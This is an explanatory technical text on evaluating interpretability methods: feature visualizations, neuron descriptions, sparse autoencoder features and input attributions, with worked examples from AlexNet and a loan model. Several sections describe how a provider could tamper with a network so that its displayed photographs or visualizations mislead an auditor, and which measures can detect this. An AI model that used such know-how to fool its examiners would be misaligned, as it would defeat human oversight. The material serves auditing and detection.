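unit A = max(0, 2 × income − 100)

unit B = min(100, 2 × income)

| Income | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 75 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Both units have a minimum activation of 0 at an income of 0 and a maximum of 100 at an income of 100. Neither activation falls as income rises, and both graphs consist of straight segments. An examiner who receives only those two points can't tell the units apart. For an applicant who earns 50, unit A produces 0 and unit B produces 100. A prediction of 50 is off by 50 for both units, and any other prediction is off by more than 50 for one of them. The examiner can't even tell whether the activation is closer to the top or the bottom of its range. Geirhos and colleagues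 prove that nobody can guarantee this weaker kind of prediction either.

This example doesn't depend on the flat stretches. Because unit A produces 0 for every income up to 50, a search for its low point could have stopped at 30 and revealed the difference. But suppose unit A instead rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the range, and unit B rises from 99 to 100 over the second half, so that each has exactly one low point and one peak. At an income of 50 they still produce 1 and 99, so no prediction can guarantee an error below 49.

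A guarantee requires knowing a lot about the unit in advance. If the activation is constant, or a straight line in a single input, the two points determine it. A tight limit on how steeply the activation can change also helps. A unit that can rise by at most 1 for each extra thousand of income has to follow a straight line to get from 0 to 100. With a limit of 2, units A and B are both possible again. For *convex* functions, whose slope never decreases, the guaranteed error might shrink from half the range to a quarter, but no further.

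With two inputs, knowing that a unit follows a straight-line relationship isn't always enough to identify it from its highest and lowest points. Suppose one unit outputs the income and another outputs 100 minus the debt, with both inputs between 0 and 100. Both units give their highest output for an income of 100 with no debt, and their lowest for no income with a debt of 100. But for an applicant with an income of 100 and a debt of 100, the first unit outputs 100 and the second outputs 0. Geirhos and colleagues note that it may be possible to recover straight-line units if the inputs have no bounds or the search includes certain constraints.

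These are worst-case theorems, so they don't show how often trained networks contain units that would mislead an examiner. The counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, so they are hard to dismiss as unrealistic. But training on real photographs may favour units whose peaks are informative, a question Geirhos and colleagues leave open. Because the theorems concern the worst case, they don't conflict with the experiments in which people predicted activations better than chance. People may guess well for the units that networks usually learn, but they can't tell from the picture alone when a unit is an exception.

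Geirhos and colleagues offer limited evidence about which units are easier to interpret. For 84 units, they measured how sharply the search for a picture changed direction in its first steps. People predicted activations better for units whose searches began straighter, though the correlation between the angle and their performance was modest (−0.36). Straightness over the whole search had no significant relationship with performance, so the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

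They recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it. If a picture suggests that a unit responds to fur, the examiner can test that idea on photographs with and without fur.

### Scoring a description in words

To test an idea like that on many inputs, an examiner has to put it into words. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats a description as a prediction. The description "pets" predicts that a unit will be active for inputs that show pets and inactive for the rest, so an examiner can compare that prediction with the unit's actual activations.

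The result depends heavily on which score is used. In one example, six photographs show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit activates for the three pets and no others. *Recall* is the share of activating photographs that fit the description, and *precision* is the share of photographs fitting the description that activate the unit. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the number of photographs that do both divided by the number that do at least one.

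| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that responds to pets, the overly general description "animal" scores as well on recall as "pet" does, and the overly specific "dog" scores as well on precision. A common test is to show people only the photographs that activate a unit most and ask whether the description fits. This amounts to measuring recall, so it wrongly passes descriptions that are too general.

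The problem is worse for units that are rarely active. Suppose a collection has 100,000 photographs, 2,000 of which show dogs, and a unit is active only for the 200 that show dogs in snow. The description "dogs" has perfect recall. It also correctly predicts, for 98.2% of the photographs, whether the unit is active, because most of them have no dog and don't activate the unit. Its IoU is only 0.1, which shows that the description is too broad.

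Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of the scores. Like randomization tests for attributions, both tests spoil something and check whether the result changes. They start with a correct description and the list of inputs it fits. One test removes about half the inputs at random, as if the description were too specific. The other adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, as if the description were too general. A useful score should fall in both cases. Of 18 scores, only five passed: IoU, the closely related F1-score, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall didn't fall for any unit when the list became too long.

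How the examiner selects the inputs matters as much as the score. Some researchers have a language model predict a unit's activations from its description, then correlate the predictions with the real activations on a sample that is half strongly activating inputs and half random ones. When the list became too long, correlation fell for only 60% of units with this sample, compared with 99.9% when inputs were drawn uniformly at random. In the snow example, 25 random photographs have roughly a 64% chance of including no dog without snow, in which case nothing in the sample contradicts "dogs". But with purely random sampling, the examiner needs a great many inputs to find enough that activate a unit that rarely responds.

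Looking for the most informative counterexamples is more efficient. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, describes checks that use new examples of the property along with "hard negatives", inputs that are easy to confuse with it. For "dogs in snow", the hard negatives would include dogs on grass and wolves in snow. The examples should be new because a description will fit the inputs it was based on.

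### Features from sparse autoencoders

No short description fits a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual hypothesis for such mixed units, which is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons and therefore spread each property over several of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is an additional network that tries to separate the properties again. It rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of *features* from a large set, of which only a few are active at once, and then reconstructs the original activations from those features. In training, it minimizes

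reconstruction error + λ × total feature activation

where λ sets how strongly the training favours using few features.

Examiners can test descriptions of these features the same way they test descriptions of units. But many features are active very rarely, and the weaker scores fail in such cases. Automated systems also have only activating examples to work with. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a system that writes feature descriptions, includes a filter in which a language model compares a proposed description with passages that activate the feature, with instructions to be wary of vague descriptions such as "important words". That helps, but passages that fit the description without activating the feature would test it more directly. The survey also recommends checking whether a description fits unrelated features equally well, since such a description isn't specific to this feature.

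*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) examines features in a model that generates images over many steps. A feature isn't always most often active at the steps where it can reach its highest activation. For one feature, the picture that activated it most strongly came from a stage where the feature is less active, so the picture may not represent what the feature usually does.

The examiner also has to check the autoencoder. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) studies what happens when the reconstruction replaces the original activations and the rest of the model runs on it. If the output changes, the features have left out something the model uses, and even perfect descriptions of every feature wouldn't cover it. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that reconstruction quality depends on the model, the training data and the training settings. It also found that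 features were more stable than neurons, though neither was as fully distinguishable as ideal basic units would be. Features that reappear in another trained autoencoder are more reassuring than features that don't, but the survey warns that recurrence doesn't validate a description of what a feature means.

A description of a unit may also be correct without showing how the model decides. The survey distinguishes three claims about a feature related to sentiment: that it predicts whether a text is positive, that changing it can make the model write more positively, and that the model uses it when judging sentiment. The scores above test only the first claim. Testing the third requires an intervention, such as ablating the loan model's postcode unit.

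## Comparing every unit before and after a suspected change

An examiner sometimes has two versions of a model, such as the one a provider submitted for approval and the one it runs a year later. Suppose both classify photographs equally well, but the photographs that most strongly activate one unit used to include terriers and now include barrels. The unit may have stopped responding to terriers, or it may respond to them much as before, with only its few top examples replaced. The examiner can't tell which happened from the top photographs or the model's accuracy, because Nanfack and colleagues showed that someone can change the top photographs for every unit in a layer while the network keeps almost all its accuracy.

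Four measures help in comparing units before and after a suspected change. Two compare a unit with its earlier version, and two test whether its old behaviour appears in the other units of the layer.

### Comparing a unit's old and new rankings

The examiner runs the same large set of images through both versions and ranks the images by how strongly they activate the unit. The *Kendall rank correlation* then compares the two rankings pair by pair:

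τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose one ranking of five images is a b c d e and another is b a d c e. Five images form ten pairs. The rankings disagree on two pairs, (a, b) and (c, d), and agree on the other eight, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Like the Spearman correlation, τ ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Because the score uses the full ranking, it reflects the unit's behaviour on ordinary images as well as on the few that people look at. This also makes it insensitive to changes at the top. Suppose a unit ranks 1,000 images, and its ten strongest all drop to the bottom without changing order among themselves. Someone who looks only at the top ten sees an entirely new set. But the only pairs that change order are those between one of the ten and one of the other 990, which is 9,900 pairs out of 499,500, so τ is still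 0.96. With 10,000 images it would be 0.996. A high score therefore shows that most of the unit's behaviour is unchanged, but the examples people are shown may still be different.

### Comparing what the photographs show

To measure how much the displayed photographs changed in content, Nanfack and colleagues use CLIP, a separate model that turns each image into a list of numbers. Images with similar content get similar lists, so the examiner can calculate an average similarity between two sets of photographs. The measure, which they call CLIP-δ, is

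CLIP-δ = (similarity of old to old − similarity of old to new) / similarity of old to other units' old

"Old" and "new" here mean the unit's top photographs before and after the change. Suppose the old photographs have an average similarity of 0.75 with each other, 0.60 with the new ones, and 0.60 with the old photographs of other units. CLIP-δ is then (0.75 − 0.60)/0.60 = 0.25. The new photographs resemble the old ones no more than a different unit's photographs do, so a score of 0.25 here amounts to a complete replacement rather than a 25% change.

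CLIP also processes the whole photograph, without information about which part activated the unit. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and its top photographs change from cows in a meadow to golfers on a fairway. CLIP-δ will probably be high, although the unit still responds to grass. If the photographs instead change from cows in a meadow to cows in a barn, the score may be lower because every photograph shows a cow, even though the unit no longer responds to grass.

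The rank correlation and CLIP-δ can also move in opposite directions. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, applied both measures to two layers of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, after changing the layers in another way. In the last convolutional layer, Conv5, the rank correlation averaged 0.746 and CLIP-δ was 0.364. In the layer before it, the rank correlation was −0.276, so more pairs had changed order than had kept it, but CLIP-δ was only 0.282. Conv5's displayed photographs had therefore changed more in content, even though its units had kept more of their overall behaviour. An examiner who used only one of the measures to judge both kinds of change would rank the two layers wrongly on one of them.

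### Looking for the old behaviour in other units

If a unit's behaviour has changed, another unit may have taken over the old behaviour. Nanfack and colleagues call this the *whack-a-mole problem*.

To look for such a move, the examiner compares the old version of the unit with every other unit in the new version of the layer and records the best match. A good match alone proves little, since many layers contain near-duplicates from the start. In a 2023 preprint of their paper, Nanfack and colleagues therefore divide it by the best match that already existed:

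cross-unit score = best match with another unit in the new version / best match with another unit in the old version

The rank version of this score uses Kendall correlations for the matches, and the CLIP version uses the similarity of the top photographs. The published paper describes the scores the same way and treats values below or close to 1 as a sign that the behaviour hasn't changed.

Suppose that in a small layer, unit 1 ranks five images a b c d e, unit 2 ranks them b a d c e, and no other unit matches unit 1 better than unit 2 does. The correlation between the two units is 0.6. The units then swap behaviours, and the next layer adjusts so that the output stays the same. Unit 1's correlation with its own earlier ranking falls from 1 to 0.6. The new unit 2 matches the old unit 1 perfectly, so the cross-unit score is 1/0.6 = 1.67. Comparing across units shows an examiner that the behaviour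 moved to unit 2, whereas comparing unit 1 only with its earlier self would suggest that it had lost some of its behaviour.

The CLIP version of the score can rise much less. Suppose a unit's old photographs have an average similarity of 0.85 with each other, and before the change their similarity to the nearest other unit's photographs was 0.80. Even if another unit takes over exactly the same photographs, the score will be only 0.85/0.80, or about 1.06, so a value barely above 1 can indicate a complete relocation.

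### The results for AlexNet

The published paper reports averages over all 256 units of AlexNet's Conv5 layer. Nanfack and colleagues changed the displayed photographs of one version of the network in a test they call "push-down". The table compares that version with one that had only received some further ordinary training.

| Measure | Further training only | Displayed photographs changed |
|---|---|---|
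| Same-unit rank correlation | 0.969 | 0.530 |
| CLIP-δ | 0.001 | 0.249 |
| Cross-unit rank score | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| Cross-unit CLIP score | 0.999 | 0.963 |
| Accuracy | 56.5% | 56.2% |

If few images tie, a correlation of 0.530 means that 23.5% of all image pairs changed order, compared with about 1.5% after ordinary training. Replacing a few displayed photographs could not reorder nearly that many pairs, so the units' behaviour did change on average. But more than three quarters of the pairs kept their order, so much of the original behaviour survived.

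The cross-unit CLIP score of 0.963 means that the old photographs had a slightly weaker match elsewhere in the layer after the change than before. This is evidence that the old behaviour did not move wholesale to other units.

The cross-unit rank score of 0.048 is harder to interpret. Under the preprint's formula, ordinary training that leaves the units almost unchanged should score about 1, because the best match hardly changes, but the published table gives it 0.058. The reported numbers therefore can't be on the formula's scale, and 0.048 can't be read as far below the alarm level of 1. The changed version scored no higher than the one with ordinary training, so this measure also gives no sign of an average rise.

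The averages also cover very different units. Nanfack and colleagues show the five strongest photographs for three of them:

| Unit | Subjects before | Subjects after | Rank correlation | CLIP-δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mosques, a stupa, a teapot, a cocktail shaker | Binoculars, a tripod, a soap dispenser, a beer bottle, a mortarboard | 0.575 | 0.238 |
| 170 | Peacocks, a bell pepper | Green snakes, a police van, a tree frog | 0.639 | 0.181 |
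| 9 | Mostly terriers | Barrels, a space heater, a salt shaker | 0.072 | 0.447 |

Unit 9's new ranking is almost unrelated to its old one, which can't be seen from the layer's average of 0.530. For units 2 and 170, Nanfack and colleagues conclude that the order of the images didn't change severely and that probably only a subset, including the displayed photographs, moved. That subset would have to be fairly large, because lowering the correlation to 0.575 just by moving images from the top of the ranking to the bottom would require moving about 12% of all images. Unit 170 may also have kept more of its behaviour than its new photographs suggest, since a bell pepper, a green snake and a tree frog could all activate a unit that responds to green.

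An average can also hide relocations. If ten of the 256 units had relocated completely, with a cross-unit CLIP score of 1.06 each, and the rest scored 0.959, the average would still be 0.963. Nanfack and colleagues also plotted each unit separately. The best match after the change was usually weaker than the best match before it, and where it was stronger, the difference was small. The plot is more reassuring than the average, but if a complete relocation can raise the score by only a few percent, a small difference doesn't rule one out.

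Nanfack and colleagues looked more closely at one such case, unit 193. After the change, unit 163 displayed photographs similar to those unit 193 used to display, which suggests a relocation. However, unit 90 had already displayed similar photographs in the original network, which could reasonably explain the cross-unit CLIP score of 0.991. Unit 163 may still have taken something over from unit 193, because the score compares only the best matches and doesn't register an additional copy that is about as good as the existing one. Nanfack and colleagues acknowledge that their relocation measures may be imperfect and that validating them would require inspecting every unit.

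### When a behaviour splits between units

All the cross-unit scores compare one unit with one other unit, so they can miss a behaviour that several units now share. Return to the small layer, and suppose that unit 1 originally had activations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the images a to e. After the change it responds to something else, and two units that used to have little in common with it have divided its old behaviour between them:

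| Unit | a | b | c | d | e | Correlation with old unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old unit 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| New unit 2 (unchanged) | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| New unit 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| New unit 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |

The best match for the old unit 1 is still unit 2, at 0.6, as it was before the change. The cross-unit score is therefore 0.6/0.6 = 1, which does not flag a change. But the activations of units 3 and 4 add up to 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the next layer adds them, it receives the same input it used to get from unit 1, and the model decides as it did before. The score would then wrongly support the claim that the old behaviour is gone.

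Testing every pair wouldn't fully solve this, because the behaviour could be spread over three units or thirty. The next layer can also weight each unit differently, so there is no finite list of sums to try.

A better method is to compare the old unit with the whole new layer at once. The examiner looks for the weights that best reproduce the old activations:

old unit 1 ≈ w₂ × new unit 2 + w₃ × new unit 3 + w₄ × new unit 4 + …

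Here, weights of 1 for units 3 and 4 and 0 for the others reproduce them perfectly. All the patterns that a group of units can produce through such weighted sums form a *subspace*, so the test checks whether the old unit's pattern lies in the new layer's subspace. The examiner can repeat the check for every old unit, or use a measure that compares the old and new layers' subspaces directly.

This finds both the swap and the split, but it needs two precautions. With 256 units and only 256 images, some set of weights will nearly always reproduce any list of activations, even a random one, so the examiner should choose the weights on thousands of images and test them on new ones. The examiner should also check how well the other units could reproduce unit 1 in the old version. If they could already do so, a good fit in the new version is not evidence of a move.

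Even with these precautions, a good fit shows only that the old information is still available in the layer, not that the next layer uses it. A poor fit doesn't prove that the information is gone, since the next layer could recover it by a rule other than a weighted sum, such as taking the larger of two activations when both exceed some level. Like the full ranking, the fit can also miss a change in the images that activate a unit most strongly. If a unit responds unusually to ten images out of 100,000, those ten barely affect the average error, so the examiner has to calculate the error for the most strongly activating images separately.

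An examiner also can't tell from comparing subspaces whether the pictures of individual units are right, because a layer can keep exactly the same subspace while every unit in it responds to something new.

The cross-unit scores also cover only the layer that contains the original unit, so they would miss a behaviour that moved to an earlier or later layer. Extending the search takes little compute in a small network. AlexNet's five convolutional layers have 1,152 units in total, so comparing every Conv5 unit with all of them takes about 295,000 comparisons. Dividing by the best earlier match becomes more important in this wider search, because a good match is more likely to occur by chance when there are more candidates.

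### Looking further down the list

If someone has changed only the top of a unit's list, the simplest remedy is to look at more of the list. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024). They had altered the models to make the synthetic pictures show unrelated subjects, with little loss of accuracy. In one network, the picture for a unit that responds to wolf spiders resembled a Dalmatian after the change. They compared the 100 photographs that activated this unit most before the change with the 100 that did so afterwards. The number of photographs in both sets divided by the number in at least one was 0.56, so the sets shared about 72 photographs.

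Only one Dalmatian appeared among the new 100, but it was in first place. To an examiner who looked only at the strongest photograph, it would have seemed to confirm the misleading picture, even though the top nine were mostly spiders. In another model, the picture for a feature that responds to assault rifles had come to resemble a penguin. The overlap was 0.84, or about 91 photographs in common, and none of the new 100 showed a penguin.

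The examiner needs the original model to measure the overlap, but not to look at the 100 photographs. The examiner can also test whether the feature responds to a particular subject, but has to think of that subject first. Bareeva and colleagues report the probability that a randomly chosen photograph of a subject activates the feature more than a randomly chosen photograph without that subject, where 0.5 is chance. This was 1.00 for assault rifles both before and after the change, and rose from 0.50 to 0.62 for penguins. The feature still separated rifles from everything else almost perfectly and was only slightly better than chance at penguins, so its picture had changed far more than its behaviour.

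These results are good, but the case was easy. The changes were designed to leave the models' responses to ordinary photographs unchanged, so ordinary photographs revealed the original behaviour, as expected. In further examples, the top nine did change substantially, and sampling more widely often, but not always, recovered the original subject. Bareeva and colleagues also warn that the method depends on labelled test photographs and may work less well on unfamiliar kinds of images.

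It is less clear how well wider sampling works when someone has changed which photographs are displayed, as Nanfack and colleagues did. If 12% of a million photographs have left the top of a unit's ranking, the examiner could look at the strongest 100, or even 10,000, without seeing any of them. Drawing photographs from every level of activation would help, because the old subjects must still appear somewhere. But if photographs of peacocks now activate a unit only weakly, they will be mixed in with many others that do the same, and the examiner may not notice that they belong together.

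### When there is no reliable original

Every before-and-after measure assumes that the earlier version is available and sound. A provider trying to mislead an examiner could hand over an "original" that it had already changed, and the two versions would then match. The comparison also assumes that unit 9 in one version corresponds to unit 9 in the other. This is reasonable if the provider continued to train the same model, but not if it trained a new one from scratch, because the numbering of units is arbitrary. Further training alone also changes a model somewhat, so the examiner needs a baseline, such as the 0.969 for AlexNet, to judge whether a difference is suspicious.

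Some warning signs appear within a single model. After Nanfack and colleagues changed the top photographs in Conv5, the synthetic pictures of the units they examined stayed largely the same. One of these pictures still suggested cats, although most of the unit's top photographs showed goldfish. An examiner who looks at both kinds of picture would notice the mismatch, which is a good reason to test that unit on photographs of both cats and goldfish. The mismatch doesn't prove tampering, since a unit may respond to several things.

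If the two kinds of picture agree, the examiner can't rule out a change, because Nanfack and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone can alter both together with less than a one-point loss of accuracy. When they did this, almost every unit in the changed layer had nearly the same synthetic picture. The average CLIP similarity between units was 0.983, compared with 0.911 and 0.872 in the two Conv5 versions where only the photographs had changed. A layer whose units all seemed to respond to the same thing could hardly tell a thousand kinds of object apart, so the examiner should doubt the pictures. But a change that gave each unit a different misleading picture wouldn't produce this similarity.

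They also found that the original picture of one Conv5 unit returned when they kept only the 30% or so of the weights leading to it that most influenced its activation. The examiner can run this check without an earlier version by remaking the picture at several levels of pruning and seeing whether its subject changes. Heavy pruning can also alter what an untouched unit responds to, so a changed picture isn't necessarily evidence of tampering. For comparison, the examiner should prune several units that nobody suspects and see how much their pictures change.

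## Testing attributions of a decision to its inputs

Even a correct picture of every unit wouldn't tell the refused applicant why the bank turned her down. An attribution addresses her case by scoring each input's contribution, but "contribution" can mean several things, and the common methods measure different ones:

- The *gradient* measures how much a tiny change in an input would change the output.
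- *Gradient × input* multiplies the gradient by the input's value.
- *Integrated Gradients* moves in small steps from a reference input to the actual one and adds up each input's effect along the way.
- *SHAP* switches the inputs from reference values to actual values in different orders and averages the effect of each switch.
- *LIME* runs the model on slightly altered copies of the input and fits a simpler model to the results.
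- *Guided backpropagation* calculates a gradient but discards negative values on its way back through the network.
- *GradCAM* scores regions of an image using the gradient at the last convolutional layer.

Suppose an applicant earns 10, owes 15 and lives in an unlisted district, so his score is 0. His gradient is zero for both income and debt, because a small change in either would still leave his income below his debt. The reference applicant, who earns 50 and owes 10, scores 40. Integrated Gradients attributes 35.6 points of the 40-point difference to income and 4.4 to debt, while SHAP attributes 37.5 to income and 2.5 to debt.

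All three calculations are correct, since they measure different things. The zero gradient shows that a slightly higher income would not have helped this applicant, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know whether his income mattered.

### Scrambling the model

If an attribution explains a model, it should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test of heatmaps:

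1. Calculate the heatmap for a photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the last layer's weights with random numbers and calculate the heatmap again.
3. Do the same to the layer before it, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new heatmap with the original.

A companion test uses a second network trained on shuffled labels. That network can only memorize its training images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

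The gradient and GradCAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed because its heatmaps barely changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using the model. Someone who saw a crisp outline of a bird could easily have believed that the network had recognized the bird.

For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps. The bird in the test image stayed visible in the heatmap through several rounds of scrambling the network's weights, and the rank correlation with the original heatmap stayed high when they ignored plus and minus signs. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a reference, so the image's own structure appears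 in the heatmap whatever the network does.

A method can also fail a sanity check because of the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images because it highlighted the right object and produced clearly different heatmaps for a random network.

Passing a randomization check is also weak evidence. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) noticed that guided backpropagation did poorly on tests that scrambled the network but clearly beat the gradient on tests that blurred the highest-scored regions of the image. They found two reasons for the conflict.

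One problem is that the test favors noisy heatmaps. A heatmap of fresh random noise has no correlation with any other heatmap, so it appears to change as much as a heatmap can. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps explain why they do well on the test.

The other is that scrambling from the last layer down leaves the earlier layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the lake in a photograph of a fish, no later layer can use the lake, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful heatmap will therefore leave out the lake both before and after scrambling. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and one group is ten times as active as the other. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that when the active group raises that unit's activation, the quieter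 group has only about a 3% chance of raising it by more. We should therefore expect some similarity between the heatmaps, and a method whose heatmaps change completely may be the worse one.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether scrambling has any effect, not to rank methods. A method can still pass this check and be wrong. Suppose a program calculates correct attributions for the loan model and then swaps the scores for debt and postcode. Its output changes whenever the model changes, so it passes, but it gives nearly every applicant a wrong explanation.

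A catalogue of tests from DFKI, a German AI research centre, also describes a test in which the attribution should stay the same. The examiner changes the inputs and adjusts the first layer so that the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose the bank's software adds 100 to every income and the model subtracts it again before doing anything else. No decision changes, but gradient × input now gives the refused applicant's income a score of 140 instead of 40, a fault that scrambling the model wouldn't reveal.

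### Deleting the highest-scored inputs

A *deletion test* replaces the inputs with uninformative values, starting with the highest-scored, and records the output after each replacement. If the output depended on the highest-scored inputs, it should change quickly. An *insertion test* starts with an uninformative input and restores the highest-scored parts first.

For the refused applicant, who earns 40 and owes 15, the attribution gave 10 points each to income and postcode and 5 to debt. If the examiner replaces income, then postcode, then debt with their reference values, the applicant's score rises from 15 to 25, then 35, then 40. A rival explanation ranks debt first, then income, then postcode, and replacing them in that order raises the score to 20, then 30, then 40. The score rises faster in the first order, so the test correctly favours the first explanation.

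But the result depends on the replacement values. The most common choice for images is zero. Here is the applicant's score after replacing one input at a time, where a zero postcode counts as unlisted:

| Input replaced | Score with the reference value | Score with zero |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 25 | −10 |
| Debt | 20 | 30 |
| Postcode | 25 | 25 |

With zeros as the baseline, debt looks like the main reason for the refusal, and her income seems to have helped her. It did help compared with having no income, but that isn't the comparison she wanted.

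*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the replacement value can determine which method scores best on a deletion test, even for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients are among the methods that get the best possible score when the examiner replaces inputs with zeros, but the plain gradient gets it when the examiner adds random noise instead. The ranking also changed with the replacement in the paper's comparison of more than 15 methods, which used ResNet50 and over 2,000 photographs.

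The outcome of a deletion test is partly predictable from how the attributions were calculated. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) found that filling in zeros favours attributions also calculated with zeros, and that another way of handling missing inputs likewise favours attributions calculated with it. An attribution method may therefore score highly only because it treats missing inputs the same way the test does.

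### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike the images the network was trained on. If the output changes sharply, the examiner can't tell whether the network lost information it relied on or responds erratically to unfamiliar images.

Picard and colleagues measured how far the altered images were from normal ones. Insertion had given much more stable rankings than deletion, but 80% of its score came from images far outside the normal range, while 80% of deletion's score came from images that were still fairly normal. None of the existing replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the images realistic. Their own replacement, an image synthesized to leave the network's second-to-last layer inactive, does better on the two criteria combined, but it makes the examiner depend on a kind of feature visualization.

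Another remedy is to retrain the model on the altered inputs. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. The examiner deletes the highest-scored pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the altered images and measures how much accuracy is lost. The new model has been trained on images with blacked-out patches, so the patches' unfamiliarity can't cause the loss by itself. This takes a lot of computing because the examiner needs an attribution for every training image and a full training run for every attribution method and amount of deletion.

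A more serious problem is that the examiner ends up testing a different model. Suppose the bank's files also contain applicants' employment history, which predicts defaults better than postcode does, but the bank's model doesn't use it. If the examiner follows a correct attribution and deletes the postcode, the new model learns to use employment history and does well. If the examiner follows a wrong attribution and deletes employment history, the new model has only the postcode to learn from and does worse, so the wrong attribution gets the better score.

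Cai and colleagues found that, with 90% of the pixels removed, the test ranked three well-known attribution methods below random deletion. They blame negative scores, which a pixel gets if it counts against the chosen label, for instance because it fits another label even better. Deleting the highest-scoring pixels first leaves these pixels in place, and the new model can learn the right label from them.

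Cai and colleagues therefore propose keeping the highest-scored pixels and deleting the rest. To save time and stay closer to the original model, they retrain only its last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster. On three small datasets, Integrated Gradients now came out best every time. They take this as support for their test because theory predicted it, but that reasoning is circular if the examiner wants to know whether the theory is right. The test can at least contradict the theory, since Integrated Gradients did hardly better than random on a larger image network called SwinT.

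They suspect cancellation is part of the reason. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², Integrated Gradients compares the point (1, 1) with the reference (0, 0) and gives both inputs a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. As with the two cancelling units in the loan model, a zero doesn't show that an input had no influence.

A method can get a good deletion score without explaining the model's decision. Cai and colleagues report that Wang and Wang (2024) optimized the score directly by searching for the sequence of deletions that changes the output most. Such a sequence can score well, but it shows how to disrupt the output, which may have little to do with how the model reached it. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) instead trains the model so that its attributions get better insertion and deletion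 scores. This may well make the model easier to explain, but once someone has optimized a score, even without meaning to mislead, an examiner can no longer use it as an independent check.

### Planting a feature that the model must use

None of these tests has a known right answer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, created one by altering the training data:

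1. Collect photographs of two bird species and give each photograph one of two labels by coin toss, so that nothing in the photographs predicts the label.
2. Add an artifact, such as a watermark, to every photograph with one of the labels.
3. Train a network. If it labels over 95% of new photographs correctly, it must be using the artifact.
4. Measure what share of the attribution falls in the area that the artifact can alter.

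The area that a test accepts as a correct attribution has to include places where an artifact could have been but isn't. Suppose images with one label have a watermark at the top and images with the other label have one at the bottom. A network could use only the top edge and predict the second label whenever the watermark is missing there. A test that accepted only the visible watermark would then reject a correct attribution to the top edge.

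Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of artifact, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. The attribution should then have fallen almost entirely inside the area, but none of the five methods they tested achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the attribution in an area that covered 40% of the image. The average pixel inside the area scored about 3.3 times as high as one outside, which is clearly better than chance, but nearly a third of the attribution still went to parts of the image that did not help predict the label.

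SHAP also detected watermarks more easily when they were more visible, but examiners most need help with artifacts they can't see.

In another experiment, the birds still partly predicted the labels. If 80% of the labels stay unchanged, a network that ignores the artifact can't be expected to exceed 80% accuracy. Under the rules SHAP is based on, the artifact should receive at least 70% of the credit in a nearly perfect network, and its share can fall as the birds become more informative. SHAP's scores showed this decline for watermarks but not for the other artifacts, so a method that works for one kind of artifact may fail for another.

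For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network trained on these reviews reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using these words. They then measured the network's *attention*, the weights it uses to combine a review's words, which some researchers treat as an attribution. The changed words made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention.

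They also tried a harder version in which the articles in one half of the review matched the label and those in the other half were decoys. When the useful articles came first, one network put all its attention on them. But over 11 training runs, the average share of attention on those articles was 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. Someone who had trained only that network would have wrongly concluded that attention reveals what a model uses.

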